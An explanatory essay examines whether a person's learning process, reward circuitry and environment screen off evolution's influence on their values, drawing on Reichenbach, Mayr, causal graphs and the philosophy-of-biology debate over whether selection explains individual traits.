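# Whether evolution's influence on human values is screened off once learning and environment are fixed

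## What the claim says and the terms it rests on

People value many things, such as sweet food, company, fairness and the songs of their youth. These values are shaped both by the evolution of the species, in which some heritable variants spread and others died out, and by what each person learns to want from experience. Biologists and philosophers of science have long studied how these two influences are related, and in recent years people who study how artificial intelligence (AI) systems acquire goals have also disagreed about it.

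In 2022 Quintin Pope, a researcher on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend), claimed that if you condition on a particular person's learning process, reward circuitry and environment, "you screen off the influence of evolution on that human's values". Roughly, this means that once those three things are fixed, evolution has no further bearing on what the person values.

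Some writers on AI risk observe that evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, yet humans do not aim to do so, and argue that training an AI system on a goal may likewise fail to give it that goal. Pope replied that the learning of individual humans is better evidence about AI training than human evolution is, and he gave five reasons and a rough weighting of the evidence. A 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, *the evolution argument sucks*, continues the dispute with the related point that evolution produces a general type of body and mind, whereas a training run produces one actual system. The claim about screening off, however, concerns people, and its truth does not depend on anything about AI.

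### From selection to a taste for sweet food

A taste for sweet food illustrates the steps Pope has in mind. If a girl's distant ancestors who sought out ripe fruit ate better and left more surviving children than those who were indifferent to it, heritable variants that made fruit attractive would have become more common. An individual's selection history is the record of which heritable variants reproduced more than others among its ancestors. Success in this record means inclusive genetic fitness, which is an individual's effect on the spread of its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. A forager who fed her younger sister could raise her own inclusive genetic fitness without having a child, if the sister later had children.

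The girl carries some of those variants, which help build her brain. Part of her brain is a reward mechanism, which marks events as good or bad and so reinforces what led to them. It marks the taste of sugar as good. Her learning process is the set of rules by which experience changes her brain, including its starting state and built-in biases. These rules determine, for instance, whether she connects the pleasure with the cake, the kitchen or the grandmother who baked it. Her environment is everything outside her that her learning responds to, including other people and their culture. Hers has honey cake on feast days and parents who forbid sweets during the week.

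Thirty years later she loves honey cake, bakes it for her own children and thinks a feast is incomplete without it. These are learned values, meaning lasting preferences and aims that she acquired during her life. Inclusive genetic fitness need not be among them.

On this picture, selection affects her values only through her brain. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, calls this bi-level optimisation, a search in which an outer level sets the conditions under which an inner level does its own optimising. Selection among genes is the outer level and learning within a lifetime is the inner one. In Pope's account of an animal species, the members of a generation together go through many billions of steps of learning, then die, and what they learned is lost. Differences in their reproductive success slightly change the balance of traits in the next generation,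 and the learning starts again.

Evolutionary psychologists had made a similar distinction much earlier. In *Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology*, the philosopher David Buller quotes Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of the field, who wrote in 1987 that "Natural selection cannot select for behavior per se". In their view, it can select for mechanisms that produce behaviour. Buller's example is the gazelle, which stots (leaps high with stiff legs) when it spots a predator. A gazelle that never meets a predator never stots, but it has still inherited the disposition. In the same way, the girl inherits mechanisms that tend to produce a fondness for honey cake in a house where there is honey cake, rather than the fondness itself.

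The equipment settles more in advance in some cases than in others. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr (1961) compared two birds in *Cause and Effect in Biology*. A young cowbird grows up in another species' nest without ever seeing a cowbird, yet it seeks the company of cowbirds as soon as it is independent. A newly hatched goose accepts as its parent the first moving object it can follow. The cowbird's inherited programme specifies a definite pattern, while the goose's specifies only a capacity to acquire one. The learning process includes built-in biases, so it can cover both kinds of programme. Pope's claim is therefore compatible with a great deal of inborn structure in human wants, because whatever evolution built into the learner is part of what one holds fixed.

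### Screening off

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the term "screening off" in a book that appeared after his death, in 1956. C screens off A from B when, once one knows C, A gives no further information about B. In symbols:

P(B | A, C) = P(B | C)

The vertical bar stands for "given", so the line means that the probability of B given both A and C equals the probability of B given C alone.

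The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) illustrates the relation with a barometer. A storm is more likely when the column of mercury falls, but only because a drop in air pressure causes both. Someone who already knows that the pressure has dropped learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer.

There the screening factor is a common cause, but screening off also occurs in a chain, where A causes C, C causes B, and A has no other way of affecting B. Imagine two urns, one with 80% red balls and the other with 20%. An assistant tosses a coin. He brings out the redder urn nine times in ten after heads and one time in ten after tails. A player then draws a ball. Someone who knows only the toss should put the chance of red at 74% after heads (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) and 26% after tails. Someone who can see that the redder urn is on the table should put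 it at 80% whichever way the coin fell, so the urn screens off the coin from the ball.

Pope's claim has the shape of the chain. Let S stand for a person's selection history, L for the learning process, R for the reward mechanism, E for the environment and V for the learned values. The claim then becomes:

P(V | S, L, R, E) = P(V | L, R, E)

The equation does not require the three fixed factors to determine a person's values completely. The player who sees the redder urn still draws a white ball one time in five. Two people alike in L, R and E could have different values by chance, and the equation would still hold as long as their selection histories did not help predict which of them would hold which values.

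The relation also holds in both directions. If an observer who knows L, R and E can learn nothing more about V from S, then they can learn nothing more about S from V. Someone with a full account of the girl's brain and upbringing could not learn anything further about her ancestors' reproduction from the fact that she loves honey cake. All of this supposes full knowledge of L, R and E. An observer without it may still learn something about V from S.

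### Proximate and ultimate explanation

Biologists call an explanation of a trait proximate if it is based on present mechanism and development, and ultimate if it is based on evolutionary history. Mayr's 1961 paper made the distinction standard, using the example of why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire started its migration south on the night of 25 August.

Mayr gave four causes and held them to be equally legitimate:

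- The warbler eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter.
- In the course of its species' history it has acquired a genetic constitution that makes it respond to the right signals. A screech owl nesting next to it lacks that constitution and stays where it is.
- Its body responds to the shortening of the days, so that by late August it was ready to leave.
- On 25 August a cold air mass passed over with northerly winds, and the drop in temperature set it off.

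In his scheme, the cold weather and the response to day length are the proximate causes, and the lack of winter food and the genetic disposition are the ultimate ones. Mayr thought that a complete understanding needs both sets and that biologists had argued needlessly by treating them as rivals. He quoted the physiologist Jacques Loeb, who disputed earlier writers' explanation of leg growth in tadpoles as an adaptation to life on land. Loeb countered that feeding a tadpole thyroid gland makes its legs grow at any age, even when it is far too young to live on land. In Mayr's view, the gland explains how the legs grow and the adaptation explains why.

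In 1961 Mayr counted the warbler's genetic disposition among the ultimate causes, but by the 1980s he was drawing the line elsewhere. The Philosophers' Magazine's *The Proximate–Ultimate Distinction and Evolutionary Developmental biology* reproduces a later passage in which he defines ultimate causes as those that assemble new genetic programmes, and proximate causes as those that decode a programme during development and later life. The later wording suits Pope's claim better. Under it, the girl's genes are proximate causes when they build her learning process and reward mechanism, while the selection that made those genes common among her ancestors is an ultimate cause.

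### Three readings of the claim

The word "influence" in Pope's sentence has more than one possible meaning. The term "screening off" does not settle which one is intended, because philosophers have used it in theories of both causation and explanation, as Hitchcock (1997) notes in *Discussion*. Inferring causes from the probabilities is also open to challenge. Robert Brandon had used screening off to reconstruct an argument that natural selection acts on whole organisms, and Hitchcock argues that the reconstruction fails. Looser uses of the term mix its meanings. LessWrong's page on *screening off* extends the term from probability to causality, but explains the causal case in terms of information: if A causes B and B causes C, A provides no further information about C once one knows the state of B.

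The predictive reading is the equation itself. On this reading, Pope claims that an observer who already knows L, R and E could not forecast what a person will value any better by also knowing selection history.

On the causal reading, selection affects a person's values only through the learning process, the reward mechanism and the environment. If the girl had different ancestors but those three factors stayed exactly the same, she would be just as likely to come to love honey cake. This claim is about causal routes, which differ from information. A barometer reading gives information about a storm without affecting it. Selection is still a cause on this reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a medical example. Unprotected sex causes AIDS only by causing HIV infection, so among people who already have the virus, those who caught it through sex should be no more likely to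 develop AIDS than those who caught it another way. Unprotected sex is still a cause of AIDS, though a distal one (further back in the chain).

On the explanatory reading, selection does not help to explain a person's values once the three factors are known. This is a stronger claim than the causal reading, because many people would accept that the coin influenced the draw only through the urn and would still mention the coin when asked why the ball was red. Mayr took a similar position on the warbler. He wanted the full account to include the history of the species, even though the day length and the cold front had triggered the bird's migration.

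An older argument in the philosophy of psychology does draw a conclusion about what explains behaviour from how causes reach it. Buller sets it out as the reasoning behind individualism, the principle that a person's psychological states depend only on that person's current internal physical states. According to the argument, outside conditions can affect behaviour only by affecting the person's internal states, and the same conditions can affect different people differently, so a complete causal explanation of behaviour cites only internal states. Buller presents this reasoning without defending it as a rule for all psychology. The argument goes further than Pope's claim because it leaves the environment, as well as the ancestors, out of the explanation. It also assumes that a cause which works only through an intermediate adds nothing to the explanation, a premise that is not part of the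 causal reading.

Pope's wording fits the first two readings best. He says inclusive genetic fitness is linked to learned values through evolution's effect on the learning process and reward circuitry, which grants that evolution is a cause. He also uses the claim to sort kinds of evidence, which is a question of what can be inferred from what. He does not explicitly argue that evolutionary explanations of values are empty.

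### The genome variant

A neighbouring claim often passes for the same one. In a discussion of whether evolution "hardcoded" certain human drives, another participant in the debate wrote that evolution's influence on human values is screened off given the genome. His complaint was that "evolution selected for a drive to do X in situation Y" names no mechanism. A modern genome specifies the brain, he argued, and the open question is what solution evolution found. With G for the genome, this variant says:

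P(V | S, G) = P(V | G)

The variant does not fix the environment. Adding the environment to both sides gives P(V | S, G, E) = P(V | G, E), which still differs from Pope's claim because G comes earlier in the causal chain than L and R. Genes help to build a learning process, but so do nutrition, conditions in the womb and chance events in brain growth. Identical twins begin with almost the same genome, yet their brains are not identical. The learning process can therefore vary even when the genome is fixed, and any non-genetic link between a person's ancestry and their brain development could still affect that person's values. Fixing L and R rules out that route but leaves another, because genes also shape parts of the body, such as the gut, that belong to neither the learning process nor the reward mechanism. Neither claim follows from the other without further assumptions.

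Theoretical biology contains a claim similar to the genome variant. In *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) drew Mayr's view of causation as a graph in order to dispute it. The graph has arrows from genes and environment to traits, and from traits and environment to fitness. In that graph, a present-day trait is independent of everything else once one conditions on the present-day genes and environment. A proximate explanation of the trait then needs only those two, and an ultimate explanation separately explains how they came to be as they are. For contrast, Laland and colleagues drew a second graph, in which a developing trait alters both gene expression and the environment, and through them the selection that later generations face.

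## When fixing the intermediate causes removes the link to selection

Whether Pope's equation holds depends on which causes connect a person's ancestors with that person's values. A causal graph shows these connections. Each point is a variable, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second directly, not through any other variable in the graph. The simplest graph for Pope's claim has arrows from selection history (S) to the learning process (L) and the reward mechanism (R), and arrows from L, R and the environment (E) to the learned values (V). It has no arrow from S to V.

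The variables with arrows into V are its parents. A variable's descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it by following arrows forward, and this must never lead back to the starting variable.

The causal Markov condition connects such a graph with probabilities. In the version closest to Reichenbach's idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets out, the parents of any variable X screen it off from every set of variables Y that contains neither X nor any of its descendants:

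P(X | parents of X, Y) = P(X | parents of X)

In the graph above, the parents of V are L, R and E. S is not a descendant of V, because a person's values cannot change what happened to their ancestors. Anyone who accepts both the graph and the condition must therefore accept Pope's equation, so the main thing left to dispute is whether the graph is right.

This reasoning developed over several decades. Reichenbach held that if two events occur together more often than they would by chance, and neither causes the other, then they have a common cause that screens them off. He also used screening off to define when one event lies causally between two others, which is the position Pope gives to the learning process and the reward mechanism. In 1971 the philosopher Wesley Salmon applied screening off to the theory of explanation. He held that an explanation consists of the factors that change the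 probability of an outcome, excluding any that are screened off. Kiiveri, Speed and Carlin proposed a version of the causal Markov condition in 1984, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others built a general method of causal inference around it.

### One route, with the environment fixed

Suppose that everyone in a population has the same learning process and grows up in the same environment, with honey cake on feast days. Their ancestors differ. Some people descend from foragers among whom selection for a sweet tooth was strong, and others from foragers among whom it was weak. (If all the ancestors had faced the same selection, S would have only one value and could not help anyone to predict anything.)

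Let R be a reward mechanism that responds intensely to sugar. It is present with probability 0.9 after strong selection and 0.2 after weak selection. Let V be a lasting love of honey cake, which appears with probability 0.8 in people who have the mechanism and 0.3 in people who lack it. An observer who knows only the selection history should then expect:

- after strong selection, 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75
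- after weak selection, 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40

Selection history shifts the probability of the value by 0.35, which is the product of selection's effect on the mechanism (0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7) and the mechanism's effect on the value (0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5). If either effect were zero, selection would make no difference to the value.

An observer who also knows whether a person has the mechanism should put the probability that the person holds the value at 0.8 if the mechanism is present and 0.3 if it is absent, whatever the selection history. Selection history no longer helps predict the value, although selection did as much to cause it as before.

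### A second route through the environment

Selection also shaped the people who raise a child. Parents and neighbours who inherited a sweet tooth may keep bees and bake more often, which adds an arrow from selection (S) to the child's environment (E).

Call an environment favourable if honey cake is common in it. Suppose that a child grows up in one with probability 0.9 after strong selection and 0.5 after weak selection. To keep the calculation simple, suppose too that among people with the same selection history, those who have the reward mechanism are no more likely than the rest to grow up in a favourable environment. With the mechanism present, the value appears with probability 0.8 in a favourable environment and 0.4 outside it. For people who have the mechanism, the figures are:

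- after strong selection, 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76
- after weak selection, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60

Fixing the reward mechanism alone therefore leaves a gap of 0.16. Fixing the environment as well closes it, because the probability is then the same for both kinds of ancestry, 0.8 in a favourable environment and 0.4 elsewhere. This example counts against the shorter claim that evolution matters only through the reward circuitry, but not against Pope's sentence, which includes the environment. Pope thinks that most genetic influences on values work through differences in reward circuitry or through features of the environment that correlate with genetic differences.

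A person's environment can also reveal information about their ancestry without selection having affected that environment. Suppose finding wild honey helped people survive in a valley rich in it, and their descendants still live there. The valley caused the selection for a sweet tooth, and it also supplies the honey people eat today. Knowing that someone's ancestors were selected for a sweet tooth would then help predict how much honey they grew up with. Fixing the environment removes this link too.

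### Which paths are open

The general test for cases like these is d-separation. A path between two variables is any chain of arrows that connects them, whichever way the arrows point. A collider on a path is a variable at which two arrows meet head to head, so that it is a common effect of its neighbours on the path. A path is blocked in either of two circumstances:

- it contains a variable that is not a collider, and the observer has fixed that variable;
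- it contains a collider, and the observer has fixed neither the collider nor any of its descendants.

If the fixed variables block every path between two other variables, they d-separate those two, and the causal Markov condition implies that neither gives any further information about the other. In the honey example, four paths connect selection to the value: one through L, one through R, one through E, and one that runs backwards through the valley and then through E. L, R and E are not colliders on these paths, so fixing them blocks all four.

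The condition can imply that variables are independent, but not that they are correlated. Selection might make a value more likely through the reward mechanism and less likely through the environment, and the two effects might cancel. A researcher who found no correlation between ancestry and a value could therefore conclude that no path was open only by assuming that such cancellations do not occur, an assumption known as faithfulness.

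Finding that R screens off S from V does not establish the direction of causation either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same pattern arises if R is a common cause of S and V, or if V causes R and R causes S. Timing rules out both alternatives here, because a person's brain cannot affect their ancestors' reproduction.

### How a collider reopens a path

Fixing more variables usually blocks paths, but fixing a collider can open one. Suppose a boy will grow up in a house full of music if his ancestors were strongly selected for musical ability, so that his relatives play (S), or if a chance event in early childhood made him so passionate about sound that he begged for instruments (U), or both. S and U are independent, and each has a probability of one half. U makes him more likely to value music as an adult. To isolate the effect, suppose also that the house itself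 does not affect his adult tastes.

Before anyone looks at the house, S gives no information about U, because the four possible cases (both occurred, only S, only U, or neither) are equally likely. Once an observer knows that the house is full of music (E), the last case is ruled out. U then has a probability of 0.5 if S occurred and 1 if S did not, because only U could then account for the instruments.

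Suppose a boy loves music with probability 0.8 if U occurred and 0.3 if it did not. Among boys from musical houses, the probability of loving music is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55 for those with strong selection in their ancestry and 0.8 for those without it. Among all boys, it is 0.55 for both groups. Fixing the environment has therefore made selection history informative about values, but in a misleading direction, because boys whose ancestors were strongly selected for musical ability are now less likely to love music than the others.

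The remedy is to fix U as well, and whether Pope's three factors do so depends on what U is. If the chance event happened before birth, it is part of the brain's starting state, which the learning process as defined here already includes. If it happened at the age of three, in the course of learning, it is not part of the starting state, the rules of learning or the world outside the boy, so Pope's equation would fail. The case is plausible because children influence what their parents buy, whom they play with and how adults treat them.

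Most chance events don't stop the intermediate causes from screening off selection. A theorem that Pearl and Verma published in 1991 covers graphs in which each variable depends on its parents and on a remainder that stands for everything left out. If the remainders are independent of one another, the causal Markov condition holds. This is because, as Arntzenius (2005) explains in *Notes to Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, once the direct causes of a quantity are fixed, the only input left is independent of everything except that quantity's own effects. An accident of learning that affects only whether a girl loves honey cake is a remainder of this kind. It makes her values harder to predict but provides no information about her ancestors. The boy's accident is different because it affects both his surroundings and his values.

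Some philosophers doubt that the remainders are always independent. Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory whose process makes a chemical with probability 0.8 and releases a pollutant whenever it does. Once the process has started, the probability of getting both products is 0.8, rather than the 0.64 that independence would give. Clark Glymour objected that no such factory exists. A single accident of brain growth with two effects would raise the same problem if the graph left it out, but adding the accident to the graph would solve it.

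### What the list has to contain

For the equation to hold in general, the fixed factors have to include every variable that could leave a path open:

- **The starting state.** This is the brain as it is before experience begins to change it. If genes specify some preferences directly, those preferences belong here.
- **Built-in biases.** Two learners with the same experiences and the same rewards can still come to want different things if one is readier than the other to make a particular connection.
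- **Other people.** Parents, siblings and neighbours have selection histories of their own, which often overlap with the child's.
- **Culture.** Recipes, feasts and rules about sweets reach the child from earlier generations, and they may have changed along with the genes.
- **Chance in development.** The observer has to fix any accident that affects both a person's values and another factor on the list.

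The list should also include the gut and the rest of the body, which Pope's three factors leave out, because a child who gets cramps from honey may learn to avoid the cake.

An observer must also record the intermediate causes in enough detail. Suppose the sugar mechanism comes in an intense and a mild form. Among people who have the mechanism, 80% have the intense form after strong selection and 30% after weak selection. The probability of loving honey cake is 0.9 for people with the intense form and 0.5 for people with the mild one. An observer who records only that the mechanism is present will find a probability of 0.82 after strong selection (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) and 0.62 after weak selection (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5). The gap closes once the observer records which form each person has. A noisy measurement of the mechanism would leave a similar gap. However, *Stochastic Einstein Locality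 Revisited* (2007), a paper on quantum physics, notes that finer descriptions can destroy screening off, as coarser ones can.

Reward mechanisms change with age, most obviously at puberty, so fixing R means fixing its whole course up to the time when we ask about the person's values. The environment should be fixed only up to that time, because later environments can be effects of those values. For example, a woman who loves baking may move to a street of bakers for that reason. If her ancestry also made the move more likely, because relatives already lived there, her new address is a collider between S and V, and fixing it would open a path between them.

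### Whether the claim is true by construction

A critic can object that a list this long makes the claim true by construction. If the learning process includes everything inside the person that matters, and the environment includes everything outside, then every parent of V is on the list by definition, and the causal Markov condition implies that evolution is screened off. The same argument would show that everything that happened before the girl was born is screened off, including her grandmother's childhood, so it isn't particular to evolution. Pope himself seems to find the reasoning close to obvious. In a later exchange he compared evolution to programmers, who affect a trained AI system only through such things as its training data and training conditions, and asked where else the system's properties could come from.

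The extreme version of the long list makes the screening-off claim trivial. If "learning process" meant the adult brain in its present state, it would already contain the adult's values, so fixing it would screen off the environment and the reward mechanism as completely as it screens off evolution. This is a good reason to define the learning process by its starting state and its rules.

Shortening the list answers the objection. Someone might claim that once we know a person's measured response to sugar and what their household ate, ancestry has no remaining link to a love of honey cake. That could easily be false, and a study could refute it by finding that ancestry still improves the predictions. The person making the claim has to settle the list before seeing the results, because otherwise they could respond to any failure by adding another factor and saying that the environment had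 included it all along.

A leftover correlation might come from an unrecorded feature of the household, a measurement that was too coarse, or a collider that the study fixed by accident. It might also not reflect any causal connection. In an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain are correlated because both have risen for centuries. Genes and customs also change gradually over generations, so a study that followed a few peoples through time could find a similar correlation between them.

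The objection is right about the longest list. With that list, the claim rules out little more than dead ancestors influencing living people without any intermediate cause, which hardly anyone believes happens. The claim is still useful for identifying which facts would make further knowledge of selection redundant. How many of those facts anyone needs in practice is an empirical question that can't be settled from the graph.

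### Brandon, Sober and the nearer cause

Philosophers of biology had already argued about whether screening off can pick out the cause that matters most. In *The Levels of Selection*, Brandon (1982) separated the question of what level selection acts at from the question of what its units are, and used Salmon's notion of screening off to answer the first. He mainly compared an organism's phenotype (its actual body and behaviour) with its genotype (its genes). If a moth's colour is fixed, birds will catch it equally often whichever genes produced the colour, so the phenotype screens off the genotype from reproductive success. The reverse does not hold, because moths with the same genes can differ in colour and so in their chances of being caught. Brandon concluded that selection acts directly on the phenotype and only indirectly on the genotype.

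The honey example has the same asymmetry. Once an observer knows that R is present, learning S does not change the probability of the value. An observer who knows only that selection was strong gives the value a probability of 0.75, and should revise that to 0.8 on learning that R is present or to 0.3 on learning that it is absent.

Sober's *Screening-Off and the Units of Selection* (1992) disputed three of Brandon's proposals: that screening off captures the sense in which selection acts directly on phenotypes, that it can characterise the problem of levels of selection in general, and that an event which screens off an earlier one in a causal chain is the better explanation of the outcome. The third matters most here because it would make Pope's equation a reason to prefer explanations by learning to explanations by selection. Brandon and several colleagues replied on all three points in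 *Sober on Brandon on Screening-Off and the Levels of Selection* (1994). *Screening-Off and Natural Selection* (1996) then raised problems that it argued both sides had disregarded.

*Screening-off and The Levels of Selection* (1995) identifies a weakness in Brandon's main case. The pressure on a car's accelerator and the position of its throttle are both correlated with engine speed, but if the throttle position is fixed, the pressure makes no further difference. The throttle screens off the pedal simply because it comes later in the causal chain. A phenotype also comes later than the genes that helped build it, so it would screen them off from reproductive success whether or not the organism was the right level at which to describe selection. The paper calls Brandon's approach suggestive but unsuccessful, and proposes a revision for cases in which the two levels are properties of the same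 physical thing and neither comes before the other.

The same point limits what we can conclude from Pope's equation. The learning process, the reward mechanism and the environment screen off selection because they are causally closer to the person's values, but something closer still will screen them off too. For example, the state of a woman's brain on the morning of a feast screens off her upbringing from whether she bakes a honey cake that afternoon. If being screened off made a cause useless for explanation, her upbringing and reward mechanism would be as useless as her ancestors' reproduction, yet Pope relies on both to understand how values form.

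## Whether selection explains the traits of an individual

On the explanatory reading of Pope's claim, selection does not help explain a person's values once we know how they learn, what rewards them and where they grew up. In 1984 Elliott Sober defended the broader claim that natural selection never explains why a particular individual has its traits, whatever else we know about that individual. If he was right, the reproduction of the girl's ancestors does not help explain why she has a sweet tooth, whether or not her learning and environment screen it off.

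Sober compared natural selection to a rule that admits children to a classroom only if they can read at third-grade level. The rule explains why everyone in the room can read at that level, but not why one pupil, Sam, can, because Sam could already do so before he was admitted. Sober thought that selection likewise explains the make-up of a population, while inheritance and development explain the traits of each member.

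The Negative View, as philosophers call it, is that natural selection cannot explain why an individual has the traits it has. In *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, Witteveen (2019) states it as the claim that when selection has favoured one trait over another in a population, it cannot explain why any individual born into that population has the favoured trait rather than the other.

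Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, shows that a quick argument for crediting selection with the girl's sweet tooth fails. The argument is that selection for a sweet tooth helps explain why her ancestors had children, which helps explain why she exists, and that whatever explains why she exists also explains why she has a sweet tooth. The last step is the mistake. If her ancestors also did well because they had an appendix, the same reasoning would make the appendix part of the explanation of her thumbs. Sober gives a similar example, in which his taste for sweet things explains why the waiter brings him a dessert, but not why the dessert is cake rather than ice cream.

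### Sober's family tree

The failure of the quick argument does not show that the Negative View is true, so Sober argued for it using a small family tree of organisms that each have one parent. Selection favours a trait G over an alternative B. Organism 2 leaves no offspring. Organism 3, which has G, leaves two, organisms 4 and 5, which also have G. Sober accepts that selection explains why organism 3 has two offspring and organism 2 has none, but he denies that it explains why organism 4 has G rather than B.

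With a premise that the philosopher Joel Pust later added, the argument has these steps:

1. Selection for G helps explain why organism 4 has G rather than B only if organism 4 would have had B had selection favoured B.
2. Organism 4 could not have had any parent other than organism 3.
3. If selection had favoured B, organism 3 would either have left no offspring or have left offspring with the same traits as its actual ones.
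4. So organism 4 would either not have existed or have had G anyway. In neither case would it have had B.
5. Selection for G therefore does not help explain why organism 4 has G rather than B.

Other defenders extended the argument to traits that depend on many genes and to species that reproduce sexually. Applied to people, it implies that if selection had favoured foragers who ignored fruit, the girl's ancestors might have died childless and someone else might have been born instead of her, but selection would not have made the girl herself indifferent to sugar.

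This conclusion is compatible with the honey example, in which strong selection made the sugar mechanism more likely. An observer who learns that a woman descends from strongly selected foragers should become more confident that she has the mechanism. Sober can agree, because the example compares different people with different ancestors, whereas he asks what would have happened to the same woman if selection had gone differently.

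### Neander's reply from cumulative selection

The philosopher Karen Neander objected that Sober had considered only selection in a single step, whereas complex traits arise through many steps that build on one another. She used a lottery to show how much this matters. A player wants a ticket that matches seven drawn numbers, each between 1 and 30. A player who picks seven new numbers at random each time should expect to need 30⁷ tickets, or about 22 billion. A player who can keep every correct number and change only the wrong ones needs at most about 210 tickets on average, even if the numbers have to be matched one after another.

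The lottery analogy explains in retrospect how something as unlikely as an eye could have come from something as simple as a light-sensitive membrane, without implying that evolution aims at a target. Neander distinguished such cumulative selection from a stack of increasingly fine sieves. Gravel poured in at the top comes out fine at the bottom, but the last sieve alone would have given the same result, because the sieves only sort stones that were there from the start. In cumulative selection, new variation keeps appearing, and what survived earlier affects what can appear next. A mutation that improves a simple eye does nothing for an animal without one, and selection is why so many animals had simple eyes in which the mutation could occur.

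Neander concluded that selection helps to create complex traits, and so helps explain why an individual has them. Arthur (2026), who sides with Neander overall, notes in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* that Sober accepted the claim about creation. But Sober rejected the inference to the individual. However many rounds of selection there have been, the last animal got its eyes from its parents and its own development, and different selection in an earlier round would have led to different animals. Selection can therefore explain why there are eyes for animals to inherit without explaining why this animal has eyes rather than lacking them.

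Witteveen adds that the case against Sober requires that the same organism could have had different parents but, as later discussion has shown, does not require cumulative selection.

### Whether an organism could have had other parents

Origin essentialism is the doctrine that an organism necessarily has the parents it actually has. Sober's argument is invalid without it, since organism 4 might otherwise have come from a parent with B. The philosopher Mohan Matthen questioned this assumption with the example of a sexual species in which organism 1 mates with organism 2 under one kind of selection and with organism 3, which has different genes, under another. The two possible offspring share a parent, and Matthen asked what entitles Sober to assume that they are different individuals. Several critics of the Negative View have also argued that a scientific account of selection should not depend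 on everyday intuitions about identity.

Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, replies that Sober's opponents depend on assumptions about identity just as much as Sober does. They can claim that the girl would have lacked a sweet tooth under different selection only if they can say which person in the imagined history is her. In ordinary life this is usually easy. A runner who thinks she would have finished a half-marathon with more training is imagining a person whose life matches her own until the training changes. But even everyday explanations can fail to meet this requirement. Helgeson imagines explaining why he arrived at work at nine, rather than half past, by the fact that he did not die in his sleep. This doesn't explain why he wasn't late, because if he had died, the person arriving at half past nine would have been his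 colleague Charlotte.

In the evolutionary case, the imagined history departs from the real one before the individual exists. Nobody in the imagined history has a life that can be traced back to a beginning shared with the real one, so the usual method of identifying an individual fails. Sober's opponents would need another rule for counting someone as the same individual, and Helgeson finds that none of them has worked one out. Witteveen thinks they would also have to show that a change in selection could cause that same individual to be born to different parents.

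Helgeson suggests that the two sides may have been answering different questions. Many of Sober's critics ask why you or I have an opposable thumb, and leave out the "rather than". If that is all they want to explain, they can appeal to selection without necessarily contradicting Sober, and without settling who would have been whom. Stegmann takes a middle position in *What can natural selection explain?*. He argues that selection can explain one specific kind of fact about individuals and their traits, but rejects some of the positive side's arguments.

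### The moth and the counterfactual test

Birch accepts all of Sober's claims about parentage but disputes step 1. Step 1 applies a general test, under which a cause explains why one outcome occurred rather than another only if changing the cause would have produced the other outcome. Birch thinks the test fails whenever two independent factors each prevent the other outcome. For example, a traveller bound for Paris is stuck in London because there are leaves on the line and the train drivers are on strike. Neither clearing the leaves nor ending the strike would alone have got her to Paris, so by this test neither factor helps explain why she is in London, even though a good explanation would mention both.

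Birch's biological example is a dark moth whose parents carried a gene for dark colouring. Selection against pale moths was so strong that pale parents would have died before they could breed. If the parents had carried the pale gene, this moth would not have existed, so it would not have been pale. The test that ruled out selection therefore implies that the parents' genes do not help explain the moth's colour. Birch finds that absurd and concludes that the test is a bad one.

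Birch instead adopts a procedure from the philosopher Michael Strevens, which is to construct the most plausible story in which the alternative outcome occurs and then identify the events that had to change. He applies it to an asexual organism with the genes A and B, in a population where individuals with only one of the two leave no lasting line of descendants. The most plausible story in which that organism has a and b includes two mutations that did not actually happen. Selection must also differ in that story, because otherwise the lineage would have died out between the two mutations. Selection therefore helps explain why the organism has A and B.

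Birch expects the same result wherever unfit intermediate forms separate a trait from its alternative, as when we ask why a bat has fur rather than feathers. He thinks this result matters most for an individual's fit with its surroundings. Someone could fully understand how a chameleon grows its sticky tongue and gripping claws and still be amazed when it climbs a tree and catches an insect.

Witteveen answers that Birch has overlooked an assumption, since asking why a moth is dark rather than pale presupposes that the moth exists. The phrase "the moth is not pale" can mean that the moth exists and is dark, or that no such moth exists. Strong selection does not guarantee the first, because it affects whether the moth exists but not its colour. Pale parents do not guarantee the second, because they would have bred successfully without the selection. The moth is therefore not like the traveller,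 because two independent factors do not each guarantee the result on either meaning. The right comparison is with a moth that exists and has pale parents. It would be pale, so the parents' genes pass the test after all.

Witteveen applies the same reasoning to the asexual organism. The organism exists in the imagined history only if selection was different there, but the mutations alone determine which genes it has. Witteveen thinks that asking for a single explanation of both its existence and its genes confuses the question of why the organism exists with the question of why, given that it exists, it has these genes rather than others. Selection helps explain why the organism exists, and Sober never disputed that.

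Witteveen has the better argument on the question as Sober posed it. But this is a limited result, because the argument treats the individual's existence as given, and the tongue of Birch's chameleon still needs explaining. The Negative View does allow a two-part explanation. The chameleon got its tongue from its parents, and selection explains why such tongues became common among tree-dwelling animals that eat insects.

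### When selection maintains the surroundings

The philosopher Tim Lewens described a case that avoids the puzzle about parents. In it, a trait develops normally in an individual only if a certain proportion of the surrounding individuals also have it, and selection maintains that proportion. If selection changes, the proportion changes, and an individual who would otherwise have developed the trait may not.

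The girl could be such an individual if children come to love honey cake only in villages where most adults already have a sweet tooth, and if selection has kept the sweet tooth common among her neighbours. If selection had acted differently on the neighbours' families while her own parents stayed the same, she would have been the same girl but would have grown up without the taste for honey cake, which satisfies Sober's test.

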